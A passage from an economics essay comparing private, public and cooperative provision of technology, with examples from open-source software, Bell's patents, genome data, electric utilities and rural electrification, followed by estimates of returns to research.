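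The economist Robert Allen called this kind of sharing "collective invention" in 1983, after finding it among English ironmakers. Bessen and Nuvolari describe two American cases. A Boston textile company patented its power loom in 1815 and licensed it for a one-time fee of $15 a loom. Each loom the company ran itself earned more than $200 a year, so it soon decided that licensing was not worth the trouble. From 1866, makers of Bessemer steel, a cheap new kind of steel, pooled their patents and had to open their plants to one another. Over the next decade, the gap between the price of a steel rail and the cost of the iron in it fell by 78 percent. In 1877, steel first took more than half of the American rail market, and the steelmakers closed the pool to newcomers.

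The steelmakers shared their knowledge for about as long as it benefited them. Anyone who builds on knowledge that companies share voluntarily risks the companies ending that sharing, unless they have given up the legal right to end it.

### The web, Linux and Apache

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to help physicists find each other's documents. On 30 April 1993, CERN released the web's basic software into the public domain, so anyone could use or change it without paying royalties.

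At the time, many more people used Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota. But that spring the university had announced that it would charge some users for its server software, the program that sends out documents, and developers began to avoid it. Berners-Lee later wrote that this made him press CERN for a release without conditions. The web had about 500 known servers at the end of 1993 and about 10,000 a year later, while Gopher declined. Public institutions had developed both systems, so their different fates are better evidence about the terms of access than about ownership. But this is only one comparison, and the web probably also gained a great deal from Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures alongside text, which a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois released in 1993.

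Linux and Apache are open-source software, so anyone may read, change and pass on their source code. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began Linux in 1991 as the core of an operating system, the program that manages a computer's hardware. Other volunteers had already written most of the system's other parts. Torvalds soon adopted their licence, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes on the same terms. A company can therefore sell Linux, but it cannot close its improved version to others the way the steelmakers closed their pool. By late 2017 the world's 500 fastest supercomputers all ran Linux.

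Apache, a web server program, began in 1995 when people who ran websites started combining their fixes to the University of Illinois's server, whose main author had left. About a year later, Apache was the most widely used server on the web, ahead of products from companies such as Netscape and Microsoft. This is direct evidence that companies don't always develop technologies better than others do.

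Both projects also met Benkler's conditions for successful volunteer work, because contributors could write separate pieces and wanted to use the result themselves. Linux did much worse among users who could not write code. Only a few percent of desktop computers run it, and it reached most of its ordinary users through Android, Google's operating system for phones.

### What open-source software is worth

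Open-source software has no price, so sales can't measure its value. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to measure it by estimating how long programmers would need to write each widely used package from scratch, then multiplying that time by programmers' wages. They combined data on the open-source code in companies' products with data on the code that companies' websites used, as The Decoder describes in *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*.

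The supply-side value, $4.15 billion, is the cost of writing every package once. The demand-side value, $8.8 trillion, is the cost if every company had to write for itself all the packages it used. A package that costs $100,000 to write and is used by 20,000 companies adds $100,000 to the first figure and $2 billion to the second. The second total is about 2,100 times the first because many companies use the same code. For comparison, companies spent about $3.4 trillion on commercial software in 2020, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Open source software worth lot more than you pay for it* (2024).

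Neither figure measures how much better off society is. The first is a cost, and code that was cheap to write can be very valuable or worthless. The second assumes that thousands of companies would each write the same program, but some would share the work, buy a version from a software company or do without. If one company wrote the $100,000 package and sold it to all 20,000 users for $50 each, they would pay $1 million in total, instead of $2 billion to write it separately. The $8.8 trillion is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the companies would lose without free software. It leaves out benefits to other people, such as the customers of start-ups that could not have afforded to begin without it.

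The estimate also depends on the wages assumed, falling to about $2.6 trillion with Indian wages and rising to about $13 trillion with American ones. Heise online's *Harvard study* reports that more than $5 trillion of the estimate comes from software in one programming language, Go, although rewriting the Go packages once would cost only slightly more than rewriting those in JavaScript. The total must therefore depend heavily on how many companies use a fairly small number of packages.

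### Bell's patents after 1956

Natural experiments give better evidence on what happens when private knowledge becomes free to use. In 1949 the American government sued the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The 1956 settlement did not break up the company, but it required the company to license all its existing patents, 7,820 in total, without royalties. These made up 1.3 percent of all patents in force in the United States. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because Bell Labs did so much basic science and war work.

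*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared about 4,500 of these Bell patents with about 70,000 from other owners. It matched each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that other inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so the study used citations to measure further invention. The two groups had almost the same number of citations until 1954. From 1955, when the outlines of the settlement were becoming known, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 percent among individual inventors and young, small companies, and about 6 percent among the rest.

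Four large companies that already had the right to use Bell's patents did not cite them any more than before. This check is convincing because these companies should also have cited the patents more if Bell's technologies had simply become more promising in 1955.

The settlement did not increase innovation in telecommunications, the industry it was meant to open. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's factory, so a rival could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. The published version of the study, by Watzinger and colleagues (2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation only in other industries.

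Citation counts are only a rough measure of progress, since some patents are worth far more than others. The 2017 paper values the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of them would have existed without the settlement. A more serious limit is that these inventions already existed, so opening them could not discourage the work that had produced them. Companies that expect to lose their future patents may do less research. Bell did not cut its research after 1956, but it could still charge reasonable royalties for new patents, and regulators let it earn a steady return from telephone customers. A company without that income might have cut its research.

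### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The race to sequence the human genome allows a comparison of open and closed access to similar knowledge. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for the Human Genome Project, which put its results online within a day. Celera, a company that entered the race in 1998, published its own draft in 2001 but restricted use of its data. Academics could view the data free if they agreed not to pass it on, while companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it, and all of them were gone by 2003.

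In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001. She counted the later scientific papers linking each gene to a disease or trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's restrictions reduced this research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. The gap remained in 2009, years after the data had become free, perhaps because scientists prefer to work on genes that others have already studied.

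The public project might have sequenced the most interesting genes first, which would make Celera's restrictions look more harmful than they were. So Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. That makes her result much more credible, although she could not rule out every difference between the genes.

Her study also does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its deadline up to 2003 after Celera began competing with it. If competition made thousands of genes available two years earlier, that could outweigh up to two years of restrictions on 1,682 of them. But Celera used the public project's data in its own draft, so its speed was partly due to public work.

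Bhaven Sampat and Williams later studied patents on human genes and found that, on average, they had no effect on later research. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, using the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. The most likely reason the result differs from Celera's case is that a patent application has to disclose the gene's sequence, whereas Celera controlled access to the data itself. Scientists could read about a patented gene and begin work, and many university researchers paid little attention to patents anyway. Some gene patents could still do harm. One company used its patents to stop other laboratories from offering tests for inherited breast cancer, before the American Supreme Court ended patents on natural human genes in 2013.

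Patent studies in other fields also reach different results. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that when a court struck down a patent, citations to it rose by 50 percent. Watzinger and colleagues point out that people go to court over unusually important patents, which probably block more research than ordinary ones. These studies suggest that opening knowledge helps most when the owner controlled something newcomers could not work around, and when those newcomers could still reach customers.

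### What companies contribute

Defenders of companies can fairly object that companies built much of this commons. The Cornish mines had shareholders who wanted profits. In 2017 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that companies fund, reported that unpaid programmers had written less than a tenth of recent changes to Linux, while Intel alone had supplied more than a tenth. Companies also do work that volunteers tend to avoid. Red Hat tested versions of Linux, supported them for years and answered customers' calls, and IBM paid $34 billion for it in 2019.

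These companies benefited from contributing. A chip maker sells more chips if Linux runs well on them, and a company that depends on Apache doesn't have to reapply its fix after every update if the fix is in the shared version. A commons lets users improve the technology themselves without first agreeing on a price with its owner, though it does not remove the spillovers between makers and users that worried Bresnahan and Trajtenberg.

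The objection works well against the claim that volunteers could replace companies. It does not show that a company had to own Linux, since Intel and IBM invested in it knowing that competitors would benefit. It also leaves out that a student started Linux and that Apache grew out of a program written at a university. Companies mostly joined after others had shown that the software worked, much as they had with computers.

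### Who pays for maintenance

Companies are less generous with routine maintenance of free software. Software needs constant repair as people find security flaws and the programs around it change. A company pays for repairs to its own products from its sales revenue, but each user of a free program can hope that someone else will repair it.

In early 2014, some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL, software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors, yet the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time worker. That April, researchers revealed a flaw in it, known as Heartbleed, that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of hundreds of thousands of servers. A group of large technology companies then promised several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects.

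Widely used open-source software can depend on a single volunteer. For years one unpaid programmer, who had spoken openly about his mental health, maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping him and gaining his trust, then hid a back door in the code in 2024. A Microsoft engineer found it before it had spread widely, after noticing that logging in to his test machines took half a second too long. He could find it because the code was open, but the attack had been much easier because the project depended on one tired volunteer.

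Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou found that 5 percent of open-source developers had created 96 percent of the demand-side value (quoted in Willison 2024). Depending on so few developers is dangerous, but it also makes the problem cheap to fix. If maintaining code for a year cost a fifth as much as writing it, maintaining all widely used packages would cost about $830 million a year, less than 0.03 percent of what companies spend on commercial software. It is hard to get thousands of companies to share that cost when each can avoid paying. Since 2022, Germany has funded some of this work with public money while leaving the programs under their maintainers' control.

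## The same service under private, public and cooperative owners

Suppose two American towns of about the same size began making electricity in 1895 with the same kind of generator. A company owned one plant, and the city owned the other. If one plant later used much less coal per unit of power, neither the technology nor the period could explain the difference. Comparing Edison's lighting system with ARPA's network can't rule out such explanations, because the projects differed in much more than who paid for them.

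Comparisons of this kind mainly test how well each kind of owner deploys a technology. City and company plants could buy equipment from the same few manufacturers, so their records don't show which kind of owner would have designed a better generator. The two may also have faced different taxes, subsidies and regulations, and towns did not choose between city and company ownership at random.

### City and company power plants in 1898

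Regulation makes the comparison difficult for most of the twentieth century, because after 1907 American states usually based electric companies' prices on their costs. A company that saved money on coal might soon have to pass the saving on to its customers, so it had less reason to cut costs. If such a company performed badly, the cause could be private ownership or regulation.

Hausman and Neufeld's *Property Rights versus Public Spirit* (1991) avoided this problem by using data that the US Commissioner of Labor collected in 1897 and 1898. It compared each plant with a "frontier", the best performance in the data. For example, suppose three plants produce the same amount of power. Plant A uses 8 workers and 120 tons of coal, plant B uses 24 workers and 40 tons, and plant C uses 20 workers and 100 tons. An even mixture of A and B would produce the same power with 16 workers and 80 tons.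 That is a fifth less of each than plant C uses, so C's efficiency is 80 percent. The method does not require a formula for how coal and labour turn into power.

Hausman and Neufeld found that the publicly owned plants were significantly more efficient than the private ones. This is hard to reconcile with the model of Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, in which private owners always have lower costs. One possible explanation is that cities often built plants to light their streets, which is more predictable than supplying households and shops. If the measure of output did not fully allow for that, the city plants would look more efficient than they were. The frontier method also treats bad luck and errors in the records as inefficiency, but those should have affected both kinds of owner about equally.

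### Why cities took over from companies

Cities owned 22.5 percent of American power stations in 1902 and 50.7 percent in 1927, according to Glaeser's *Public Ownership in the American City* (2001). Their share of the power produced probably rose less, because companies were closing small stations and supplying towns from larger ones. It was still a major change, and Glaeser attributes much of the public support for it to corruption.

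An electric company needed a franchise from the city and often sold the city its street lighting, so it could profit by bribing officials to grant the franchise for nothing and to overpay for light. In Detroit, Mayor Hazen Pingree argued that private electricity cost too much, and accusations of corruption helped him win. The city's own plant began powering the streetlights in 1895, and Glaeser reports that it lowered costs significantly. New York had similar complaints but never took over its electric company, and Glaeser's best explanation is that the company was too powerful.

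City ownership brought its own kind of corruption, patronage. In Glaeser's model, public ownership is more attractive when a business depends heavily on dealings with the government and employs few people. City ownership may therefore suit power stations better than services that need many workers.

City officials could also extract money from a company by threatening it with worse terms once it had built its wires, because it couldn't easily dig them up and leave. Knowledge Problem's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* describes Neufeld's research on why states took over regulation. He finds that the evidence fits an effort to protect such investments and reduce corruption better than an attempt to gain monopoly profits.

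All this makes simple comparisons of cities unreliable. If cities mostly took over the worst companies, the remaining companies were better than average, and comparing them with city plants would understate what public ownership achieved. But if takeovers happened mainly in cities with able reformers like Pingree, those cities might have run any service well, and the comparison would overstate what public ownership achieved.

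The possibility of a public takeover could also change how companies behaved. Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared prices in more than 15,000 American markets and found that the gap between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940. They suggest that companies kept prices down partly because voters could demand public ownership, while elections and the growth of private supply limited what city utilities could charge. If so, ownership could still have mattered even though prices were similar. Customers may have benefited from having both kinds of owner available, and might have paid more in a country that allowed only one.

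### Size, storms and elections

Later studies disagree about which kind of owner runs a utility more cheaply, partly because the answer depends on the utility's size. *A Comparison of Costs in Privately-Owned and Publicly-Owned Electric Utilities* (Koh, Berg and Kenny, 1996) covers 121 private and 61 public utilities that generated electricity from steam in 1986. The earlier studies it describes each included no more than 30 public utilities. Some found no difference in efficiency, and one found public utilities 33 percent more efficient.

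Koh and colleagues estimated that public utilities had lower costs than private ones if they generated less than about 725,000 megawatt-hours a year, very roughly enough for 80,000 American homes at the time. Above that, private utilities had lower costs. They suggest that voters in small communities watch their officials more closely than voters in large ones. By their estimate, 83 percent of the utilities already had the cheaper kind of owner for their size.

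Public utilities' capital was also 25 to 30 percent cheaper, because investors paid no federal income tax on the interest from municipal bonds. Koh and colleagues calculate that if public and private utilities had paid the same prices, the public ones would have been cheaper only at outputs below 58,516 megawatt-hours. They attribute most of the public utilities' cost advantage to this subsidy.

That claim seems too strong. Capital accounted for less than two-fifths of public utilities' costs, so paying the full price for it would have raised their total costs by roughly 15 percent. But the formula behind the lower figure implies that a public utility producing 725,000 megawatt-hours would have had almost twice the costs of a private one at equal prices. The subsidy can't explain a gap that large, so the lower figure is doubtful. The finding that public utilities did relatively worse as they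 grew does not depend on that figure.

Kwoka's *The comparative advantage of public ownership* (2005) found that private utilities had lower costs in generating electricity, while public utilities generally had lower costs in distributing it locally to customers. He argues that public owners do better where quality is hard to specify in advance, as Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts. His earlier paper, *Governance Alternatives and Pricing in the U.S. Electric Power Industry* (2002), found that public utilities also charged significantly lower prices, even after allowing for their costs and subsidies.

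Storms are a harder test of quality. *Power to the People* examines 431 American utilities between 1999 and 2012. City utilities spent more than private ones on maintaining their local networks, yet storms significantly reduced electricity use in areas served by city utilities but not in areas served by private ones. This is evidence against the idea that private owners cut maintenance until the service suffers. Size may explain part of the difference, since one storm can cover a small city utility's whole territory but only part of a large company's.

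Public-choice theory predicts that politics will interfere more with public utilities than with private ones. *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?* (Boylan 2018) tested this with American electricity prices from 1964 to 2014, leaving out the 1980s. In the later part of the data, private utilities' prices were 0.7 percent lower in years when the state elected a governor, while city utilities' prices were 0.5 percent lower in years when the city elected a mayor. The gap between private and city utilities is small and isn't statistically significant in the least corrupt states. In the most corrupt state, private utilities' prices were about 2.5 percent lower in election years.

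Boylan's explanation is that private ownership moves political control from the city to the state. State officials regulate the companies, and voters usually know less about these officials than about their mayor. This explanation would not apply to a company that no official regulates.

Private utilities were more likely than city utilities to adjust prices when costs changed. When energy costs rose by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the chance of a residential price increase rose by 11 percentage points for private utilities and 6 for city ones. When costs fell by the same amount, the chance of a price cut rose by 8 points for private utilities and 5 for city ones. Boylan cautions that slow price changes could reflect poor management or small size rather than political interference.

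### How American farms got electricity

All these comparisons involve places that already had a supplier. In the countryside, it was unclear whether anyone would provide electricity at all. In 1930, about 85 percent of nonfarm homes in the United States had power, but fewer than 10 percent of farm homes did (Lewis and Severnini, 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*). A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. In one test in the 1920s, the industry's trade association supervised construction of lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

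In a more encouraging test between 1923 and 1928, a few farms near Red Wing, Minnesota, received power and the free use of appliances and farm machines. They used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted, mostly in the home.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, with $100 million to lend. According to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*, the agency's first head, Morris Cooke, expected power companies to do 90 percent of the work because he thought it was too complicated for country people. He offered the companies cheap loans if they would charge rates that farmers could afford.

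The companies' proposal would have cost more than $100 million and still left too many farms without power, as Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020) recounts. The companies also warned that farmers would not use enough electricity without help paying for wiring and appliances. They were right, and in 1936 Congress authorised loans for both. But by then the companies had become reluctant to take part. Many believed they would lose money at the rates the government required.

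Farmers' cooperatives received about 90 percent of the money instead, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013). Farmers paid $5 to join and had one vote each. A typical cooperative borrowed $230,000 for 25 years at about 3 percent interest, built 250 miles of line and connected around 800 customers. It usually bought its electricity from a private company. If the company asked too high a price, the administration could lend the cooperative money for its own power station, which gave the company a reason to lower it.

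The administration also supplied skills that farmers lacked. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles and removed bulky hardware, and construction crews worked along the route like an assembly line. The cost of a mile of line fell from about $2,000 to $850. Its lawyers drafted a model law that states could use to recognise electric cooperatives, and its staff trained the cooperatives' managers and bookkeepers. Some power companies sent people to farmers' meetings to suggest that members could be ruined if the cooperative failed, although a member risked only the $5 fee.

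The number of farms with power more than doubled in five years. About half of all farms had it by the end of the Second World War, and nearly all did by 1960. The loans were also cheap for taxpayers. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low interest rate was worth about $43,000 to a typical cooperative, or 19 percent of the loan. At the end of 1942, only 0.7 percent of borrowers were behind on their repayments.

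### What the power was worth

Kitchens and Fishback estimated the effect of the loans by comparing changes in 1,377 rural counties during the 1930s. They controlled for other federal programmes and for distance to existing power lines, because the administration preferred projects close to them. They also checked that counties which later received loans had not already been doing better in the 1920s. The average loan was $77 per farm in 1967 dollars and raised the value of farm output by about 3 percent. Farm output in the counties with loans still fell by about 12 percent in the Depression, but it would have fallen by about 15 percent without the loans. The effects outside farming were mostly small.

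Output figures omit much of what electricity did for households, such as pumping water and lighting rooms, so Lewis and Severnini used land prices and incomes to estimate what power was worth to farm families. They compared 2,162 rural counties as large new power stations opened nearby between 1930 and 1960. These stations mainly served cities, so farmers' demand had little influence on where companies and governments built them.

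A typical farm would have given up 24 percent of its yearly income for electricity, or $2,400 in 1990 dollars. About 60 percent of the total gain came from better homes. A mile of line cost $13,500 to $16,000 in the early 1930s, also in 1990 dollars, and less than $7,200 after the administration's improvements. Three farms on one mile would have valued the power at $7,200 a year, so the benefits could cover the cost of the cheaper line in about one year and the older line in about two. However, the $2,400 is the value of electricity from any supplier, and it would have been lower in the 1920s, when fewer families could get credit for appliances.

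Companies did not build more of these lines, despite their value, because they could collect only what families paid for electricity, while much of the benefit came as easier housework and more valuable land. Many farmers also had no cash for wiring. Econ Focus adds an explanation from John Neufeld, who co-wrote the 1898 comparison. In the 1920s, companies had raced to claim customers in the cities. By the 1930s, large holding companies owned many of these companies and felt little pressure to expand into the countryside before a competitor did.

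### Could the power companies have done it?

The historian Richard Hirsh objects that this story gives the government too much credit. In *Powering American Farms* (2022), he describes how agricultural engineers at public universities, with support from power companies, worked out which electrical machines would pay for themselves on a farm. By his count, companies quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933. He argues that the government's programme later built on what the companies and universities had learned. He also finds that, until 1950, private companies had connected more farms than the administration had.

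Casey Cater, reviewing Hirsh's *Powering American Farms*, accepts that companies did not simply ignore farmers, but thinks Hirsh too often takes the companies' promoters at their word. The companies spent very little on rural electrification before 1935, and Hirsh himself says they took it up in the 1920s mainly because they feared public power. The number of farms with service quadrupled, but from such a low start that about nine farms in ten still had none.

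Hirsh's count of connections matters more for judging the companies. Kitchens and Fishback report that the administration's lines had reached more than 956,000 farms by 1940, more than had power from all suppliers combined in 1935. If both counts are right, private companies must have connected many more farms after the cooperatives appeared. Carl Kitchens told Econ Focus that the programme created competition for territory that companies had expected to take over later. Some of the programme's benefit may therefore have come through private companies.

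Companies might still have done the whole job with enough public money. They already had engineers and power stations, and Cooke made his offer before Congress approved loans for wiring and before the administration showed how cheaply it could build. The companies expected to pay at least $1,356 a mile, according to Asterisk's *How Co-ops Electrified America*, and they might have changed their minds if lines had cost $850 a mile.

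Shareholders would have wanted a profit, but probably not one large enough to rule out the projects. If investors in a typical $230,000 project had required a return 3 percentage points higher than the interest on the government's loan, the extra cost would have been about $6,900 a year, or $9 for each of the 800 customers. A farmer in 1935 would have noticed that sum, but Lewis and Severnini's estimate of the value of power comes to about $250 a year in the money of the time. A somewhat larger subsidy could have covered the extra cost.

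Subsidised companies could probably have electrified most farms, though perhaps more slowly and at greater public expense. But in 1935 they turned down the government's terms, and cooperatives accepted them. The cooperatives also let the government act without the companies' agreement, which put it in a much stronger position than if it could only have raised its offer to them.

### Privatised companies and the effect of competition

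The strongest evidence for private ownership comes from governments that sold their companies. Researchers can compare the same company before and after its sale, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between towns. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) counted more than 100 countries that had accepted privatisation as a policy. Governments raised $180 billion from privatisations at the peak in 2000, according to *Size and Impact of Privatisation* (Megginson, Netter and Chahyadi, 2005).

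Megginson and Netter surveyed the research and concluded that privatized companies became more efficient and more profitable in most settings. *Public versus Private Ownership*, a World Bank review, also found that the evidence was less ambiguous than the theory. The efficiency gains are stronger evidence than the profits, because a monopoly can earn more by raising its prices. But governments may have chosen to sell the companies with the best prospects, and they often opened the market to competitors at about the same time, either of which could explain some of the gains.

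Telephone companies show why that timing matters. Access Partnership's *Telecommunications Privatization* reports that privatisation usually came with faster growth in telephone lines, higher productivity and higher profits, while the evidence on prices, jobs and investment was less clear. The economist Scott Wallsten tried to separate the effects of ownership and competition by comparing telephone markets in 30 African and Latin American countries between 1984 and 1997. Some had privatised their telephone company, admitted competitors or set up a separate regulator, in various combinations. Competition was associated with more telephone lines and cheaper local calls. Privatisation alone did not bring these gains, though its results were better where the country also had a separate regulator.

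A country that sells its telephone company may differ from its neighbours in other ways, so Wallsten's results can't settle the matter. But they fit the theory that a state monopoly sold to private owners, and still without competitors, has good reason to cut costs and little reason to cut prices.

Evidence from electricity separates the two effects more cleanly. Until the mid-1990s, most American power companies were regulated monopolies. Many states then made their plants compete in wholesale markets, where an expensive plant could expect to sell less power. In *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (2007), Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram found that the private plants most affected cut their labour and other non-fuel costs by 3 to 5 percent compared with other private plants. Because investors owned both groups, ownership can't explain that difference.

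The same plants cut these costs by 6 to 12 percent compared with plants that governments and cooperatives owned. Ownership could explain part of that larger gap, since private plants that faced no new competition also seem to have improved more than public ones. But the figures measure changes during the period, so they don't show which plants had lower costs at the start. Competition can improve public performance as well. Fabrizio and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which city utilities with a competitor had lower costs than similar ones without.

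Rossi found that privatised electricity distributors in Latin America used labour more efficiently than public or cooperative ones, and that their labour productivity grew faster. This supports Shleifer's view that state firms often employ too many people. It is weaker evidence about total costs, because a company can reduce its own workforce by paying contractors to do the same work.

### Which owner did better at what

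| Task | Owner with the better record | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Running small power plants | Cities | Voters could watch officials closely, and in later years cities could borrow cheaply |
| Generating power on a large scale | Companies | They cut costs further when they had to compete |
| Delivering power locally | Cities on cost, companies in storms | The companies' advantage in storms may partly reflect their larger territories |
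| Adjusting prices to costs | Companies | American utilities under state regulation |
| Reaching farms that looked unprofitable | Cooperatives | They had federal loans and engineering help, and private companies sold them power |
| Expanding telephone networks | Companies | They needed competitors or a separate regulator |

These comparisons show that companies are not always better at deployment. But the public successes were mostly small and local and used technology that was already well understood, while companies did better as scale and competition increased. A city in 1898 could buy a good generator and hire people who knew how to run it. A public owner of a technology that is still changing quickly would have a much harder job, and the record of city power plants gives little guidance on how well it would do.

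A good record for established public utilities also doesn't mean that a government should buy out a private one. *Can Public Ownership Fix Our Electricity Woes?* warns that buyouts can take decades of lawsuits and political campaigns. The farm cooperatives avoided most of this by building lines where no company had yet done so.

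## Statistical estimates of who creates and who receives the gains

A power company's accounts show what it spent and earned, but not what the rest of society gained from the research behind its generators. Economists have tried to estimate such gains for whole economies. Admirers of companies often cite one estimate, that innovators keep only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, uses this estimate to argue that consumers gain the most from companies' risky investments.

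### The 2.2 percent that innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates how much of the value of new technology innovators kept in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus reasoned that if innovators kept much of the benefit, profit margins would widen when total factor productivity grew faster, but he found that they widened only slightly. In eight versions of the calculation, innovators kept between 5.9 and 10.4 percent of an innovation's value in its first year, and he took 7 percent as his central estimate.

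The innovator's share shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the innovation or improve on it. Nordhaus could not estimate the speed from his data, so he assumed a decay of 20 percent a year, which fits the evidence on how long owners keep renewing their patents. At that rate, the share is below 1 percent after ten years. A slower decay would not change the overall result much, because the same data would then imply a smaller share in the first year.

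Suppose an innovation saves society $100 in its first year. Nordhaus assumes the saving grows with the economy at 3 percent a year, and he discounts future money at 10 percent a year. The present value of all the savings is $100 divided by 0.07 (0.10 minus 0.03), or about $1,430. The innovator's profit starts at $7 and also decays by 20 percent a year, so its present value is $7 divided by 0.27 (0.10 plus 0.20 minus 0.03), or about $26.

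This comes to 1.8 percent of the total, a little less than the 2.2 percent Nordhaus reports. He does not print the formula for this step. Starting from 8.3 percent, the average of his eight estimates, gives 2.2 percent, so he may have used that average and rounded it down in the text. The difference is unimportant, since his range runs from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

More importantly, Nordhaus counts only profits above a normal return on a risky investment. The company that spent $100 million on a better motor and earned $120 million, while outsiders gained $80 million, kept 60 percent of the motor's value. But if investors normally expect 10 percent on such a project, only $10 million of its earnings is extra profit, out of a surplus of $90 million, so by Nordhaus's method it kept about 11 percent. A company can therefore keep a tiny share of the surplus and still do well. ITIF rightly points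 out that a $1 billion project with a one-in-ten chance of success must be expected to earn more than $10 billion if it succeeds, because the successes have to cover the failures. Nordhaus's normal return already allows for that risk, and the 2.2 percent comes on top of that return.

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the gains from new technology is good evidence that most of those gains go to others. It can be cited in praise of companies, but it also supports Arrow's case for public funding, because companies that keep so little of the gains can be expected to do too little research.

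Investors sometimes overestimate how much of the gains from innovation they will keep. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in the value of internet and computer companies in the late 1990s made sense only if the companies could capture about 90 percent of the gains from their technology, which would have been worth about $5.8 trillion to them. If they captured 7 percent, their value would have risen by about $410 billion. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports his suggestion that overestimating this share explains part of the bubble. Investors probably paid for more innovation in those years than their own returns could justify, though not necessarily more than society could use.

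The 2.2 percent is the share of the gains that companies kept, and it does not show who created them. Some of the productivity growth in the calculation came from sources that no American company could expect to profit from, such as university science, foreign inventions and better public weather forecasts. If half the growth came from such sources, companies would have kept about 4.4 percent of the value of their own innovations. Profits could also have been just as small a share of the gains if the government had paid for all the research and companies had only sold the products. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimate to major industries and again found that producers kept very little, but this result also describes only how the gains were divided.

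### Returns to company research

Estimating what companies contributed requires linking their research to its results. This is difficult because one company's research can help other companies, which learn from it, or hurt them by taking their customers. If the harm were larger than the help, companies might be doing too much research.

One company's research can teach other companies and also take their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010) separated these two effects by measuring how similar companies were in their technology and in their products. For example, a maker of fitness watches and a maker of hospital monitors might patent similar sensors but sell to different customers. When the watchmaker does more research, the monitor maker can learn from it without losing sales. A rival watchmaker that uses a different kind of sensor learns little and loses customers. Companies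 also do more research when business is good, which could make research look more productive than it is. To avoid this, the study used changes in state and federal tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

In that draft, the social return was about twice the private return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 to 1,985 companies. They estimated a social return of 58 percent and a private return of 14 percent. An extra $100 of research would add about $58 a year to society's output, and the company would gain about $14 of that, some of it at its rivals' expense. An earlier version of the update, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four.

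These results strongly support company research and suggest that companies do too little of it. But the gap between social and private returns may be smaller than it looks. Companies sometimes pay to license each other's technology, and a study that ignores those payments will count the knowledge they paid for as a free spillover. *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (Arqué-Castells and Spulber, 2022) included the market for technology and found a narrower gap. All these studies also cover only publicly traded companies, so they leave out most young ones.

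Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the social return to research without tracing knowledge from one company to another. They imagine that a country stops all research for a year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves one year of research spending but is always a year behind where it would have been. The United States spends about 2.7 percent of its national income on research and development, and its income per person grows by about 1.8 percent a year. It would therefore save 2.7 percent of one year's income and lose 1.8 percent in every later year. Dividing 1.8 by 2.7 gives a return of 67 percent a year. If people discount the future at 5 percent a year, each dollar of research is worth about $13.

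This method includes the cost of failed projects, but it assumes that research produces benefits immediately and causes all growth in income per person. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time. A ten-year delay lowers the estimated value of a dollar of research to about $8, and including the cost of the new equipment needed to use the ideas lowers it to between $4 and $5.30. Other corrections, such as counting the value of longer lives, raise it. They conclude that it is hard to get an average below $4. The average would be lower if workers came up with many improvements on the job without any research or investment. The calculation combines public and private research, so it can't show which has the higher return.

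### Returns to research that the government paid for

Congress may increase research budgets in a recession or cut them when inflation is high, and both conditions can affect productivity in other ways. Fieldhouse and Mertens addressed this problem in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025) by investigating why each budget changed. They studied five agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal research spending: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

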